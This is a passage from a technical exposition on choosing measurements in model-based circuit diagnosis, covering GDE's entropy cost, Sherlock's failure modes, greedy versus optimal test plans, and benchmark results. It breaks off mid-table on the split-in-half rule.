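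Liu, de Kleer and colleagues (2008), in *A unified information criterion for evaluating probe and test selection*, propose mutual information as a general standard for choosing measurements, and apply it to production plants as well as circuits. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, lists it among several norms for judging how useful a question is, along with probability gain, the expected improvement in the chance that one's best guess is right. In the example circuit after F = 10, measuring G, X or Y gives the same probability gain, since each would raise the expected probability of the best candidate from 0.323 to 0.650. Entropy separates G from X and Y because it also depends on the probabilities of the lower-ranked candidates.

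The formula requires the probability of each possible reading. GDE has a model of the circuit, so it can add up the probabilities of the candidates that predict each reading. De Kleer and Williams knew of only two other electronic diagnosis systems that proposed measurements, IN-ATE and FIS. Both relied on rules from human experts and could only estimate the probabilities of their predictions.

### One cost worked in full

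The current entropy H is the same for every point, so it can't affect the choice. GDE replaces it with 1 and calls the result a cost:

cost(x) = 1 + Σ p(x = v) ln p(x = v) + p(U) ln m

A cost of 1 means that the measurement is expected to provide no information. If every candidate diagnosis predicts one of two outcomes and the two are equally likely, the cost is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. With more than two possible outcomes, the cost can fall below zero. Its minimum for m outcomes is 1 − ln m, which is about −1.77 for sixteen equally likely values.

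In the example circuit, each component has a failure probability of 0.01 and each quantity has sixteen possible values. After F is measured as 10, the candidates in which A2, M2 and M3 all work predict G = 12 and have a total probability of 0.6501. Only [M2] predicts G = 10, with probability 0.3234. The remaining 0.0265 belongs to uncommitted candidates and is divided equally among the sixteen possible values of G, adding about 0.0017 to each.

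| Reading of G | Probability | Contribution to Σ p ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.652 | −0.279 |
| 10 | 0.325 | −0.365 |
| Any of the 14 other values | 0.0017 each | −0.148 in total |

The contributions, summed before rounding, add up to −0.793. The correction for uncommitted candidates is 0.0265 × ln 16, or 0.073. The score for measuring G is therefore 1 − 0.793 + 0.073 = 0.28.

The same calculation gives 0.34 for X and Y and 0.95 for Z. Measuring Z is nearly useless because all three leading candidates, [A1], [M1] and [M2], predict a value of 6. Measuring X, Y or G would separate one of the three from the other two.

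Those three points divide the leading candidates in the same way, so it is not obvious why measuring G should leave less expected uncertainty. Most of the difference of 0.054 between G and X comes from values that no candidate predicts. G has a 2.3% chance of showing one of them, against 0.6% for X, and such a reading would eliminate all three single faults. De Kleer and Williams explain G's advantage by saying that the candidates are more evenly balanced between its two predicted outcomes. This is true, but those outcomes account for only about 0.006 of the difference.

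Setting the number of possible values, m, to sixteen is somewhat arbitrary, but it does not determine which measurement to choose. As m grows without limit, the score of G falls only to 0.26 and that of X to 0.33.

### The run to its end

The table follows GDE's recommendations when M2's output is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high. The costs are from de Kleer and Williams, except for the final measurement of Z, where the table uses the 0.28 given by their formula instead of the 0.141 they print. The last column is the entropy of the candidates in nats, calculated from the posteriors with an uncommitted likelihood of 1.

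| Latest reading | F | G | X | Y | Z | Entropy now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| F = 10 | – | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 1.27 |
| G = 12 | – | – | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| X = 6 | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Y = 4 | – | – | – | – | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Z = 6 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.17 |

Before any reading, nothing suggests a fault and all the costs are close to 1. The outputs F and G are slightly better than the internal points because each depends on three components instead of one, so each is more likely to show something wrong. (The paper counts two components for X, Y and Z, but each is the product of a single multiplier.)

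After F is measured as 10, G is the best next measurement. G turns out to be 12, the value it should have in a healthy circuit, because the two faults cancel there. Among the remaining points, the tied leading diagnoses, [A1] and [M1], predict different values only at X. The score for X therefore drops to 0.28 (lower is better), while measuring Y or Z now looks almost useless.

After X = 6, [A1] is by far the most probable diagnosis. The best remaining measurement, Y, has a poor score of 0.90 because there is a 98% chance that Y will be 6 and only confirm [A1]. Y turns out to be 4, which means A1 correctly added 6 and 4 to get 10, so the fault must lie elsewhere. M2 is certainly broken, along with A2 or M3 or both. Measuring Z separates the two leading pairs, and the result, Z = 6, decides in favor of [A2, M2].

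The entropy rises from 0.28 to 1.27 when the first symptom appears, and again from 0.33 to 0.83 when Y contradicts the leading diagnosis. The expected entropy after a measurement can never exceed the current entropy, but a particular reading can leave the technician less certain than before. Such readings are often the most important because they correct a confident error.

Eight candidates remain after the last measurement. All contain A2 and M2, but A1, M1 and M3 might each also be broken in a way that these inputs don't reveal. Each of those three has a 1% chance of being broken, the same as before any measurements. There are no points left to measure, so the only way to learn more is to change the inputs.

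### A chain of inverters

De Kleer and Williams use a simpler device to show how the cost formula behaves. It has four inverters in a row, A, B, C and D. The input a is 1, and the signal passes through points b, c and d to the output e, which should also be 1. Each inverter has a failure probability of 0.01, except in one column of the table, where A's is 0.025. Applying the formula with two possible values at each point gives costs within 0.01 of the printed ones.

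| Point | Only the input known | e = 0, so something is wrong | e = 0, and A fails more often | e = 1, as it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.999 |
| c | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.998 |
| d | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.999 |
| e | 0.93 | – | – | – |

When only the input is known, the best point to measure is the far end of the chain. A wrong value at e has a probability of about 2%, against 0.5% at b. An outcome of probability p contributes p ln(1/p) to the expected gain, and for rare outcomes this contribution increases with p. Measuring at e therefore has the higher expected gain, even though a wrong value there shows only that one of the four inverters is broken, while a wrong value at b would show that A is. De Kleer and Williams say that the same holds for a chain of any length, but by their own formula it holds only up to about 51 inverters at this failure rate.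 In a longer chain, the best point is near the 51st.

Once e has turned out wrong, the best point to measure next is c, in the middle, because almost certainly just one inverter is broken and c has two suspects on either side. SOPHIE used this strategy, called half-splitting. In a chain of n components with exactly one broken, each equally suspect, a reading after the k-th component is wrong with probability k/n, so the entropy of the outcome is greatest when k is half of n. A chain of 64 such components would need six readings.

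Half-splitting treats all suspects as equally likely, whereas the entropy rule weights them by probability. If only one inverter is faulty and A fails 2.5 times as often as each of the others, A has about a 45% chance of being the faulty one. Reading b then splits the probability more evenly than reading c, although it leaves one inverter on one side and three on the other. Reading b is better only when A is more than twice as likely to fail as each of the others, so small differences in reliability don't change the choice.

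If e is 1, as it should be, the chain can still contain two faults that hide each other. By the formula, c is again the best point to measure, but its score of 0.998 means the measurement is hardly worth making.

These costs depend on GDE's ability to infer an inverter's input from its output. Suppose the model contains only the forward rule, from input to output. After e = 0, any candidate with A or B broken no longer predicts a value for c, even if C and D work, so the uncommitted share for c rises from 1% to about 50%. The cost of c rises from 0.31 to 0.79, just below the 0.80 for b. The middle point, c, is still the best choice, but its new cost greatly understates what measuring it could achieve. De Kleer and Williams note that such gaps in inference are usual in practice. A gap can even keep GDE from considering a useful measurement.

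### Known failure modes

GDE has no information about how parts break, so its choices can be worse than a human technician's. De Kleer and Williams point out that a program with only a weak fault model gives a light bulb the same chance of burning out as of staying lit after someone disconnects it. Their 1989 successor to GDE, Sherlock, gives each component several behavioral modes, each with its own prior probability.

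Their example is a chain of three inverters, A, B and C, with point X between A and B, and point Y between B and C. The input is 0, and the output is 0 when it should be 1. If all the inverters fail equally often and in unspecified ways, X and Y are equally good places to measure, each with a score of about 0.37.

Now suppose that A and B usually fail by sticking at 1, while C, which has a different design because it drives an external load, usually fails by sticking at 0. Each inverter works with probability 0.99, has its usual fault with probability 0.008, and has the opposite fault with probability 0.001. The remaining 0.001 is the probability of an unknown mode, in which the inverter's output can't be predicted.

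A's usual fault can't explain the symptom, because A's output should be 1 anyway. The usual faults of B and C both can. The posteriors after the wrong output are:

| Diagnosis | Posterior |
|---|---|
| B stuck at 1 | 0.426 |
| C stuck at 0 | 0.426 |
| A stuck at 0 | 0.053 |
| One inverter in its unknown mode | 0.027 for each of the three |

Y should be 1 if B is stuck at 1 and 0 if C is faulty, so measuring it separates the two leading diagnoses. Its score falls to 0.31, the value for an even split (lower is better). X should be 1 under both diagnoses, and its score rises to 0.72. Sherlock therefore chooses Y, whereas GDE rated X and Y equally.

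Sherlock can also compare different inputs. With the input changed to 1, the output should be 0, and reading it has a score of 0.89. A reading of 0 would eliminate none of the diagnoses in the table, since each stuck value is the right one for this input, but it would still be useful. Each favorite would rise from 0.426 to 0.444, and each unknown mode would fall from 0.027 to 0.014, because a component in an unknown mode had only an even chance of giving the right answer.

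Without the unknown mode, a program can run out of explanations. De Kleer and Williams write that early diagnostic programs began to make useless measurements or gave up when they met an unforeseen fault. In the three-inverter circuit, suppose C has failed by copying its input. The circuit's output is then 0 when the input is 0, and 1 when the input is 1. Sherlock requires a broken component to stay in the same mode throughout, so no combination of working and stuck inverters fits both results. A program limited to those modes would have no possible diagnosis left. Sherlock would instead give nearly all the probability to three diagnoses, each with one inverter in its unknown mode, and further readings of X and Y would identify C.

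Because Sherlock allows for an unknown failure mode, it can never prove by logic that a component is sound, only that a fault is improbable. If the evidence excludes only an inverter's usual fault, for example, the probability that the inverter is broken drops from 1% to about 0.2%. SOPHIE could declare a component sound by excluding every failure mode on a list it took to be complete. The researcher Peter Struss opposed both the unknown mode and the use of probabilities, and preferred to exclude failure modes by logical rules, bringing them in only when necessary. His approach gives firmer conclusions when the list of modes is complete, but that can rarely be guaranteed, so assigning a small probability to unforeseen faults seems safer.

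A technician who will replace any faulty inverter doesn't need to know whether inverter C is stuck at 0 or in its unknown mode. Sherlock lets its user mark such distinctions as unimportant. It then groups the diagnoses that differ only in those ways and computes the entropy over the groups, so it won't recommend a measurement just to make a distinction that doesn't affect the repair.

### When to stop

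GDE has to limit the work of choosing measurements as well as the work of making them. Computing the cost of every point takes time on a large device, so de Kleer and Williams suggest accepting the first reasonable measurement that is at least as good as an even split. They give the cost of an even split as 1 − log 0.5 = 0.7, but with the natural logarithms that GDE uses, it is 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31. The printed 0.7 may come from a base-10 logarithm, which would give 0.70, or from ln 2 itself, which is 0.69.

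With a threshold of 0.7, the program would accept a measurement that splits the probability 9 to 91, which is far from half. After F = 10 in the example circuit, it would accept whichever of X, Y or G it examined first, while with a threshold of 0.31 it would accept only G. With the stricter threshold, however, the program would sometimes have to examine every point because no measurement meets the threshold. After X = 6, for example, the lowest available cost is 0.90.

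In *Trading Off the Costs of Inference vs. Probing in Diagnosis*, De Kleer and Raiman replace the fixed threshold with an algorithm that compares the cost and likely gain of further computation at each step, using simple models fitted to experience, and chooses the best action. It behaves exactly like GDE or Sherlock when measurements are expensive, but reaches a diagnosis at a far lower total cost than they do when computation is expensive.

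Measuring ends when a candidate's probability reaches a threshold. De Kleer and Williams's suggested threshold of 0.9 would end the run above at X = 6, with the wrong diagnosis. A threshold of 0.95 would give the right diagnosis two readings later. No candidate would reach 0.98, because [A2, M2] has a probability of 0.970 after the last point is measured. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how certain the available measurements can make a diagnosis and on how much harm a mistake would do.

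*Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty* (1994) assigns each component an observation cost and a repair cost, then adds up these costs along every branch of a decision tree. An observation is worth making if it is expected to reduce the cost of later actions by more than its own cost. Decision analysts call this calculation value of information.

The technician can do a rough version of that calculation for the circuit after finding X = 6. The technician is about to replace A1, which has a probability of about 0.019 of working. Reading Y would settle whether A1 caused the wrong output, since Y = 6 would mean that A1 is faulty and Y = 4 would mean that it added correctly. The reading is worth taking if replacing A1 by mistake costs more than about 52 times as much as reading Y. It probably isn't worth taking if someone can swap the adder in a minute. If the mistake would send a machine back into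 service with its fault, the technician should read Y, even though the probability of [A1] is well above the threshold of 0.9.

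## How close one-step choices come to the best plan

GDE looks one step ahead instead of working out a complete plan of measurements. The best plan needs the fewest measurements on average, or has the lowest average cost if some measurements are more expensive than others. Such a plan is a decision tree, with a branch for each possible reading and a diagnosis at the end of every path. If all measurements cost the same, the tree's cost is the average length of its paths, weighted by the probability of the diagnosis at the end of each.

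The standard way to find the cheapest tree is to work backwards from the ends of the paths, which *Decision theoretic troubleshooting* calls rolling back the tree. At each point, one averages the costs of the branches if the next step depends on chance, or keeps the cheapest branch if the technician chooses it. This method is exact, but the tree grows exponentially. *Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty* reports that for a device with only five components and three possible observations, a tree that also includes repairs has nearly 340,000 endpoints. *Performance Bounds on the Splitting Algorithm for Binary Testing* (Garey and Graham, 1974) gives the work as up to N × 2^M operations for N tests and M possible diagnoses. For a circuit with 160 gates, one of them broken, 2^M is about 10⁴⁸.

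A cleverer algorithm probably won't remove this difficulty. Hyafil and Rivest proved in *Constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete* (1976) that finding the best tree of two-valued tests is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Pattipati and Alexandridis (1990), in *Application of heuristic search and information theory to sequential fault diagnosis*, treat the testing of electronic and electromechanical systems as a problem of this kind and use information theory to guide a search through the possible trees. *A Heuristic for Near-Optimal Troubleshooting Using AO* describes another search method, which always finds the best plan if it never overestimates the remaining cost. Entropy in bits can serve as the estimate when each measurement has two outcomes and costs one unit, because no plan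 can use fewer measurements than that on average. But the search can still take too long. Feldman, Provan and van Gemund (2010) point out in *A Model-Based Active Testing Approach to Sequential Diagnosis* that the problem is even harder if several parts may be broken at once.

### A chain where one-step lookahead loses

The chain of four inverters can show what one-step lookahead misses. Suppose the output is wrong and exactly one inverter is broken. The inverters differ in reliability, so the broken one is A with probability 0.40, B with 0.15, C with 0.10 and D with 0.35. The technician can read point b (after A), c (after B) or d (after C).

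One-step lookahead chooses c, which splits the probability into 0.55 and 0.45. A second reading, at b or d, then identifies the broken inverter, so this plan always takes two readings.

Starting at b is better. The value there is wrong with probability 0.40, in which case A is the broken inverter. If the value is right, the technician reads d. A correct value at d means D is broken, and a wrong one leaves B and C, which a reading at c will tell apart. This plan takes an average of 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.85 readings.

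Reading c first yields 0.99 bits of information, almost the maximum for a two-valued reading. But it leaves either A and B or C and D, and the two candidates in each pair have unequal probabilities, so the next reading yields only 0.81 bits on average. In the better plan, every reading yields at least 0.97 bits. Garey and Graham give the same explanation for a similar example with four possible answers and three tests, where the greedy method needs 2 tests on average and the best plan needs 1.9.

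These losses are small and sometimes zero. In the multiplier circuit after F = 10, the three leading candidates are equally likely, and each useful measurement separates one of them from the other two. Any sensible order, including GDE's, takes 1⅔ measurements on average to tell them apart.

### Guarantees and their conditions

Garey and Graham studied how much worse one-step choices can be than the best plan. Their "splitting algorithm" always picks the test that divides the remaining probability most evenly. If every two-way division of the possible answers is available as a test, the algorithm needs at most one more test on average than the best plan, a result they credit to Shannon. If the answers are also equally likely, the algorithm is optimal.

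However, they prove that the greedy method can be worse than the best plan by an arbitrarily large factor when some divisions are unavailable, even with equally likely answers and equally expensive tests. They show that the factor can be at least a tenth of log₂ M / log₂ log₂ M, where M is the number of possible answers. This bound doesn't exceed 1 until M is more than 10¹⁷, so the proof gives little reason to expect bad results on an ordinary device. They add that unequal probabilities can produce large losses with far fewer answers.

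Feldman and colleagues, citing Pattipati and Alexandridis, write that one-step lookahead is optimal under certain conditions, such as equal test costs and equal failure probabilities. Those two conditions can't be enough, because Garey and Graham's bad cases meet both. The available tests also matter, and in a circuit they usually allow only a few of the possible ways to divide the suspects. Four suspects can be split into two groups in seven ways, but the inverter chain has only three points to measure.

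Other results limit how many more tests greedy choice can need than the best plan. Sanjoy Dasgupta proved in 2004 that greedy choice uses, on average, at most 4 ln(1/p) times as many tests as the best plan, where p is the probability of the least likely answer. Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause later derived logarithmic guarantees from a property they called adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns in which the expected benefit of a test never rises as other results come in. In the inverter chain above, Dasgupta's limit is 9.2 times as many tests as the best plan, and greedy choice actually uses 1.08 times as many.

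Dasgupta's guarantee requires noise-free tests, meaning that the true answer determines the result of every test. GDE's readings are exact, so this condition holds for a candidate that predicts every value, but not for an uncommitted candidate, because it does not determine the reading.

Uncommitted candidates can also make diminishing returns fail. Suppose inverter A is known to be broken, so that its output X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the next inverter, B, has an even chance of being broken too. B's output Y is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether B works or not. Reading X alone gives no information about B, and neither does reading Y alone, so GDE's formula gives each a score of exactly 1, the score of a measurement that gives no information. But once X is known, reading Y gives 0.31 bits of information about B, because a working B must invert X. One-step lookahead misses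 this because it scores each reading on its own.

One remedy is to split each candidate into cases, one for every combination of values that its broken parts might produce. Each case determines every reading, so the tests are noise-free again. But the technician needs to know only which parts are broken, and a plan designed to find the exact case may take unnecessary readings to distinguish cases with the same broken parts.

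*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) covers problems of this type, in which test results depend on the answer only indirectly and may contain errors that repeating the test would not remove. It reports that no efficient method is known to come provably close to the best plan for noisy tests in general. It introduces a selection rule, ECED, that provably comes close when results are two-valued and the errors in different tests are independent, although the best plan in this comparison must reach a lower error rate than ECED. A digital circuit could probably be described in a way that meets these conditions, but the guarantee would apply to ECED and not to GDE's entropy rule, for which the evidence is mainly experimental.

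### Measurement counts on benchmark circuits

*One Step Lookahead is Pretty Good* (de Kleer, Raiman and Shirley, 1992) examines single faults in ISCAS-85, a standard set of digital circuits. According to Siddiqi and Huang's summary, one-step lookahead needed nearly as few measurements as optimal plans. Single faults are a favorable case because a candidate diagnosis with one broken gate leaves fewer wire values undetermined than one with many.

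Siddiqi and Huang also tested multiple faults. The only version of GDE they could obtain was written for teaching and could not solve any complete ISCAS-85 circuit, so they compared it with their own method on pieces of those circuits with 13 to 17 gates. For single faults, GDE averaged 3.3 to 3.7 measurements, depending on the size of the piece, and their method averaged 3.5 to 4.2. For triple faults, their method did slightly better, averaging 2.8 to 4.2 measurements compared with GDE's 3.0 to 4.5.

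The method represents the circuit as a Bayesian network, a graph of probabilistic dependencies. It compiles the network into a logical form that gives the exact probability of every wire's value and every gate's failure, without listing diagnoses. Each gate fails with probability 0.1, and a broken gate outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability.

For the larger circuits, Siddiqi and Huang simulated faults, gave the program the circuit's inputs and outputs, and counted how many wires it had to read. The program stopped when it had proved enough gates broken to explain the wrong output. For single faults, they broke each gate in turn and generated five abnormal observations for each. For five faults, they used 500 random cases per circuit, or 100 for circuits larger than those in the table. The averages for three ways of choosing the next wire are:

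| Circuit | Gates | Broken gates | Random order | Most uncertain wire | Most uncertain wire of the likeliest broken gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 160 | 1 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 6.7 |
| c432 | 160 | 5 | 117.8 | 68.4 | 9.4 |
| c499 | 202 | 1 | 109.6 | 58.1 | 6.5 |
| c499 | 202 | 5 | 150.0 | 95.8 | 7.2 |
| c880 | 383 | 1 | 221.0 | 26.8 | 10.8 |
| c880 | 383 | 5 | 306.4 | 79.0 | 15.8 |
| c1355 | 546 | 1 | 327.2 | 82.6 | 34.1 |
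| c1355 | 546 | 5 | 437.4 | 203.9 | 19.3 |

The rule in the last column is to find the gate most likely to be broken, then read whichever of its wires has the highest entropy. This rule needs the fewest readings in every row.

A search that halved 160 equally likely gates with each reading would take about 7.3 readings. The 6.7 readings for c432 look good by this rough standard, though the best plan might need fewer, since the outputs already rule out some gates. The 34.1 readings for c1355 are far from the best possible, since Siddiqi and Huang found faults in the same test cases with 9.3 readings on average when they first treated groups of gates as single components.

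### Why the most uncertain wire is a poor choice

Siddiqi and Huang initially chose to read the most uncertain wire, treating a wire's entropy as the information that reading it would provide. This sounds like GDE's rule, but on c432 it took six times as many readings as their final rule. They attribute this to the very large number of improbable diagnoses, which together make the estimate of information inaccurate.

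They tested this explanation by deleting the diagnoses with more broken gates than the circuit really had, though their approximate procedure may have missed some. The average for the most uncertain wire on c432 fell from 42.0 to 3.7 with one fault, and from 68.4 to 33.8 with five faults.

The single-fault result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random order improved just as sharply, from 92.3 readings to 4.5. Given that only one gate is broken, a program can find it by eliminating the others. The five-fault cases are more convincing, because the deletion halved the number of readings when the program measured the most uncertain wire but reduced it by only 15% when the order was random. The deletion must therefore have improved the choice of wires as well.

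GDE's formula suggests a more specific cause, which is that a rule based only on the wire's entropy omits a term. In the formula, the expected information from a reading is its entropy minus p(U) log m, where p(U) is the probability of the uncommitted candidates and m is the number of possible values. With two values, log₂ m is 1 bit, so the subtracted term is p(U) bits. The subtraction suits this experiment because the broken gates output 0 or 1 at random.

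A long chain of inverters shows the effect. Suppose each has a failure probability of 0.1, as in the experiment, and only the input of the chain is known:

| Inverters before the wire | Entropy of the wire (bits) | p(U) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

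The entropy of a reading keeps rising along the chain, but the expected information is greatest after the fifth inverter. By the fiftieth, at least one inverter is almost certainly broken, and the reading is nearly equally likely to be high or low, whichever inverters are broken. The most-uncertain-wire rule would choose the far end of the chain, where a reading gives almost no information about which inverters are broken.

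The circuit c432 has 160 gates, each with a failure probability of 0.1, so the expected number of broken gates is 16 before taking the outputs into account. These broken gates could make many wires uncertain, so the missing term probably accounts for part of the rule's poor performance. This explanation overlaps with Siddiqi and Huang's, because the improbable diagnoses they deleted have many broken gates and leave many wires with random values.

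But even the complete formula measures the wrong thing for this experiment, because it counts information about every gate, including gates that did not contribute to the wrong output. The prior entropy over all combinations of broken gates in c432 is 75 bits, so finding the state of every gate would take at least about 75 two-valued readings. The program could stop much earlier, once it had proved that enough gates were broken to explain the output.

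Proving a gate broken required values on that gate's own wires that contradicted the gate's rule. A value inferred through another gate didn't count, because the other gate might be the broken one. Measuring around the gate most likely to be broken collects the necessary readings in one place, whereas the most uncertain wires may be scattered across the circuit. Siddiqi and Huang did not run GDE's complete formula on these circuits, so their results don't show how much of the gap between 42.0 and 6.7 comes from each cause.

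### Probability divided by cost

Counting measurements makes sense if they all cost about the same. If they don't, a cheap reading that reveals little may be better than an expensive one that reveals more. Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017) minimize both the expected number of measurements and the cost of each in *A Generally Applicable, Highly Scalable Measurement Computation and Optimization Approach*.

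*Troubleshooting Under Uncertainty*, by Heckerman, Breese and Rommelse, also includes the cost of repairs. Suppose a device has two components, exactly one of which is broken. Repairing component 1 costs C₁ and fixes the device with probability p₁, and C₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for component 2. If the technician starts with component 1, the expected cost is C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂, because the second repair is necessary only if the first one fails. Starting with component 2 costs C₂ + (1 − p₂)C₁ on average. Component 1 should therefore come first if

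p₁/C₁ > p₂/C₂

For example, suppose component 1 has a 0.7 probability of being the broken one and costs $60 to repair, while component 2 has a 0.3 probability and costs $10. The ratios of probability to cost are about 0.012 and 0.030 per dollar, so the technician should start with component 2, even though it is probably fine. The expected cost is then $10 + 0.7 × $60 = $52. Starting with component 1 would have an expected cost of $60 + 0.3 × $10 = $63.

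The technician can use the same rule to decide when to call an expert who is certain to fix the device. If the expert charges $50, the ratio is 1/50, or 0.020. The technician should still try the $10 repair first, but if it fails, calling the expert is cheaper than the $60 repair. This lowers the expected cost to $45.

With more components, the best order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest if exactly one component is broken, the cost of a repair does not depend on the other repairs, and the technician checks only whether the device works between repairs. Real troubleshooting often violates these conditions, since inspecting a part is usually cheaper than replacing it.

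Heckerman and his colleagues therefore use the rule as an approximation. If a part can be inspected first, they replace its repair cost with the cost of the inspection plus the repair cost times the probability that the part is broken. They recalculate the probabilities and ratios as the work proceeds. For any other observation, they again look one step ahead, but in dollars instead of entropy, comparing the expected cost of starting the repairs now with the expected cost of making that one observation first.

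In 1,000 simulated cases of a car that would not start, one-step lookahead cost an average of $154, compared with $298 for a fixed order that starts with the parts that are cheapest to inspect and $457 for repairs in random order. A mechanic who always knew the cause in advance would have spent an average of $127, so no method could average less than that. One-step lookahead cost about 21% more than this minimum, but it had the important advantage of using the same probabilities that generated the faults.

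### Computing longer or measuring more

Computing time matters too. In Siddiqi and Huang's comparison, GDE took an average of 2,876 seconds (48 minutes) to diagnose a single fault in a 17-gate piece, while their method took a hundredth of a second. GDE needed 3.7 measurements and their method needed 3.8. Taken literally, these figures mean that GDE's extra computing would be worthwhile only if avoiding one measurement were worth eight hours of computer time.

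Siddiqi and Huang's program can treat a "cone", a group of gates that affects the outputs only through a single gate, as one component, and look inside only if the cone turns out to be faulty. For a single fault in c432, the program needed 0.06 seconds and 15.2 measurements with this shortcut, and 7.3 seconds and 7.3 measurements without it. A technician would surely accept the extra seven seconds to avoid eight measurements. The shortcut adds measurements because the program must find out the values of a faulty cone's inputs before it can finish the diagnosis, and some cones in c432 have more than 30 inputs.

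On c1355, the same shortcut reduced both the computation and the number of measurements. Siddiqi and Huang devised a formula that predicts the number of measurements from the circuit's structure, so that the program could choose how many cones to use. The predictions were often close for four of six circuits, but for c1355 without cones the formula predicted 9.0 measurements, while the actual average was 34.0.

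De Kleer and Raiman also thought it unlikely that anyone would find simple general formulas for the costs and benefits of further computation, so their algorithm relies on fitted models. They say the algorithm avoids the rare cases in which the computation would otherwise become unmanageably large.

### Changing the inputs

When there are no points left to measure, as at the end of the run on the multiplier circuit, a technician can still change the inputs. Feldman and colleagues assume that the technician usually can't reach internal points but can set some of the inputs, called controls. They built FRACTAL, a set of programs that search for the control settings that will leave the fewest diagnoses.

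The example circuit has four inverters and four AND gates. A control input i goes to all four AND gates. With i = 1, one output is 0 when it should be 1, and another is 1 when it should be 0. Six pairs of broken gates can explain both errors, but no single broken gate can. Three of the pairs include the AND gate that produces the wrong 1.

Setting i to 0 should make every AND gate output 0. If the wrong 1 remains, the gate that produces it must be broken, and only the three pairs that include it are left. If that output changes to 0, all six pairs remain possible, because a broken gate can still give a correct output. If a broken gate outputs 0 with probability 1/2, Bayes' rule would still halve the weight of the three pairs that include this gate. FRACTAL only counts the remaining diagnoses with the fewest broken parts, so its count would not change. Feldman and colleagues chose this count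 because reliable failure rates can be hard to obtain, and they assume that all components have the same small failure rate.

One of the FRACTAL programs picks the component that appears in the most remaining diagnoses and looks for inputs that would show whether it is broken. How well this works depends on the circuit's layout. Another program uses random sampling and a greedy search to find the inputs expected to leave the fewest diagnoses, which takes more computing but gives good results more consistently. For comparison, a third reads internal points to show how many diagnoses could be ruled out if those points were accessible. All three choose only the next step, because Feldman and colleagues consider it infeasible to find an optimal sequence of tests for circuits of the size they study.

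## When failure rates are unknown or the list of diagnoses is incomplete

So far, the technician has known each component's failure rate and, on small circuits, every candidate. Often the technician knows neither. De Kleer and Williams point out that their formula becomes much simpler if all components fail independently with the same small probability. De Kleer published the simpler version in 1990, and it works even if nobody knows the probability.

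### Counting the smallest candidates

Suppose every component has the same failure probability, ε. As ε approaches zero, the candidates with the fewest broken components get nearly all the probability. If N candidates tie for the fewest, and uncommitted candidates get a likelihood of 1, each of the N has a posterior of about 1/N for any small ε.

Let n_v be the number of these candidates that predict the value v for a quantity x. If all N predict some value, then p(x = v) = n_v/N, and the expected change in entropy becomes

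Σ (n_v/N) ln (n_v/N) = (1/N) Σ n_v ln n_v − ln N

N is the same for every point, so the best measurement has the smallest Σ n_v ln n_v. The technician only has to count how many of the smallest candidates predict each value.

In the example circuit after F = 10, the smallest candidates are [A1], [M1] and [M2]:

| Point | Predictions | Σ n_v ln n_v | Cost as ε approaches 0 | Cost at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
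| G | 12, 12, 10 | 1.39 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| X | 6, 4, 6 | 1.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Y | 6, 6, 4 | 1.39 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Z | 6, 6, 6 | 3.30 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Counting rules out Z but leaves the other three points tied. G's small advantage at ε = 0.01 came mostly from readings that no candidate predicts. Those readings require at least two faults, so they stop mattering as ε shrinks. The technician can start at any of the three points and will need the same average number of readings to separate the candidates, as long as any second reading is taken at a point where the two remaining candidates predict different values.

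The method is less reliable later in the run. After G = 12 and X = 6, [A1] is the only single fault left. The remaining points all tie at zero, so the diagnosis appears finished, although A1 is working. A cautious technician could repeat the count with the six double faults that are still possible. Y divides them four to two and Z five to one, so Y is the better check, and the reading Y = 4 exposes the mistake.

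How small ε must be depends on the size of the device. After F = 10 is measured, there are three possible single faults and nine possible double faults. At ε = 0.01, the double faults together are only about 3% as probable as the single faults together. In a device with 3,000 components and the same failure rate, double faults would be about thirty times as probable as single ones. Most of the extra faults would be unrelated to the symptom, so the smallest candidates could still help in choosing what to measure, but their posteriors would be far below 1/N.

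If the rates differ, ranking diagnoses by the number of broken components requires the smallest rate to be much larger than the square of the largest, according to *Efficient Model Based Diagnosis*. For example, if the largest is 10⁻¹⁰, the smallest should be at least 10⁻¹⁸. The earlier example, with rates of 0.05 for A2 and M2 and 0.001 for the other components, violates this condition because 0.001 is smaller than 0.05², which is 0.0025, so a double fault could start out more probable than a single one.

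The condition justifies ignoring larger candidates, but candidates of the same size may still not be equally likely. Within the limits just given, one single-fault candidate could be a hundred million times as probable as another.

The same paper assumes at first that faults rarely cancel each other out, so it rules out any component whose failure would probably have changed an output that was correct. With F = 10 and G = 12, this rules out A2, M2 and M3 and leaves A1 and M1 as suspects. The paper considers the assumption generally safe when signals can take many values, but not in digital circuits. For those, it allows for the possibility that an output is correct because the errors of two or more broken components cancel.

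### Halving the list when the rates may be wrong

Using wrong failure rates can be worse than using none. One way to avoid relying on them is the split-in-half rule, which ignores the probabilities of the known diagnoses and prefers a measurement that will eliminate half of them whatever the result. *Random vs. Best-First* (Rodler, 2022) credits the rule to a 2012 paper by Shchekotykhin and colleagues.

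A chain of inverters shows what is at stake. Suppose there are eight inverters, the output is wrong, and exactly one inverter is broken. According to the stated rates, the first is the broken one with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, and so on, down to 1/128 for each of the last two. The entropy rule will then check the inverters one at a time from the start of the chain, because each such reading splits the stated probability evenly. The average numbers of readings are:

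| Which inverter is really broken | Entropy rule | Split-in-half |
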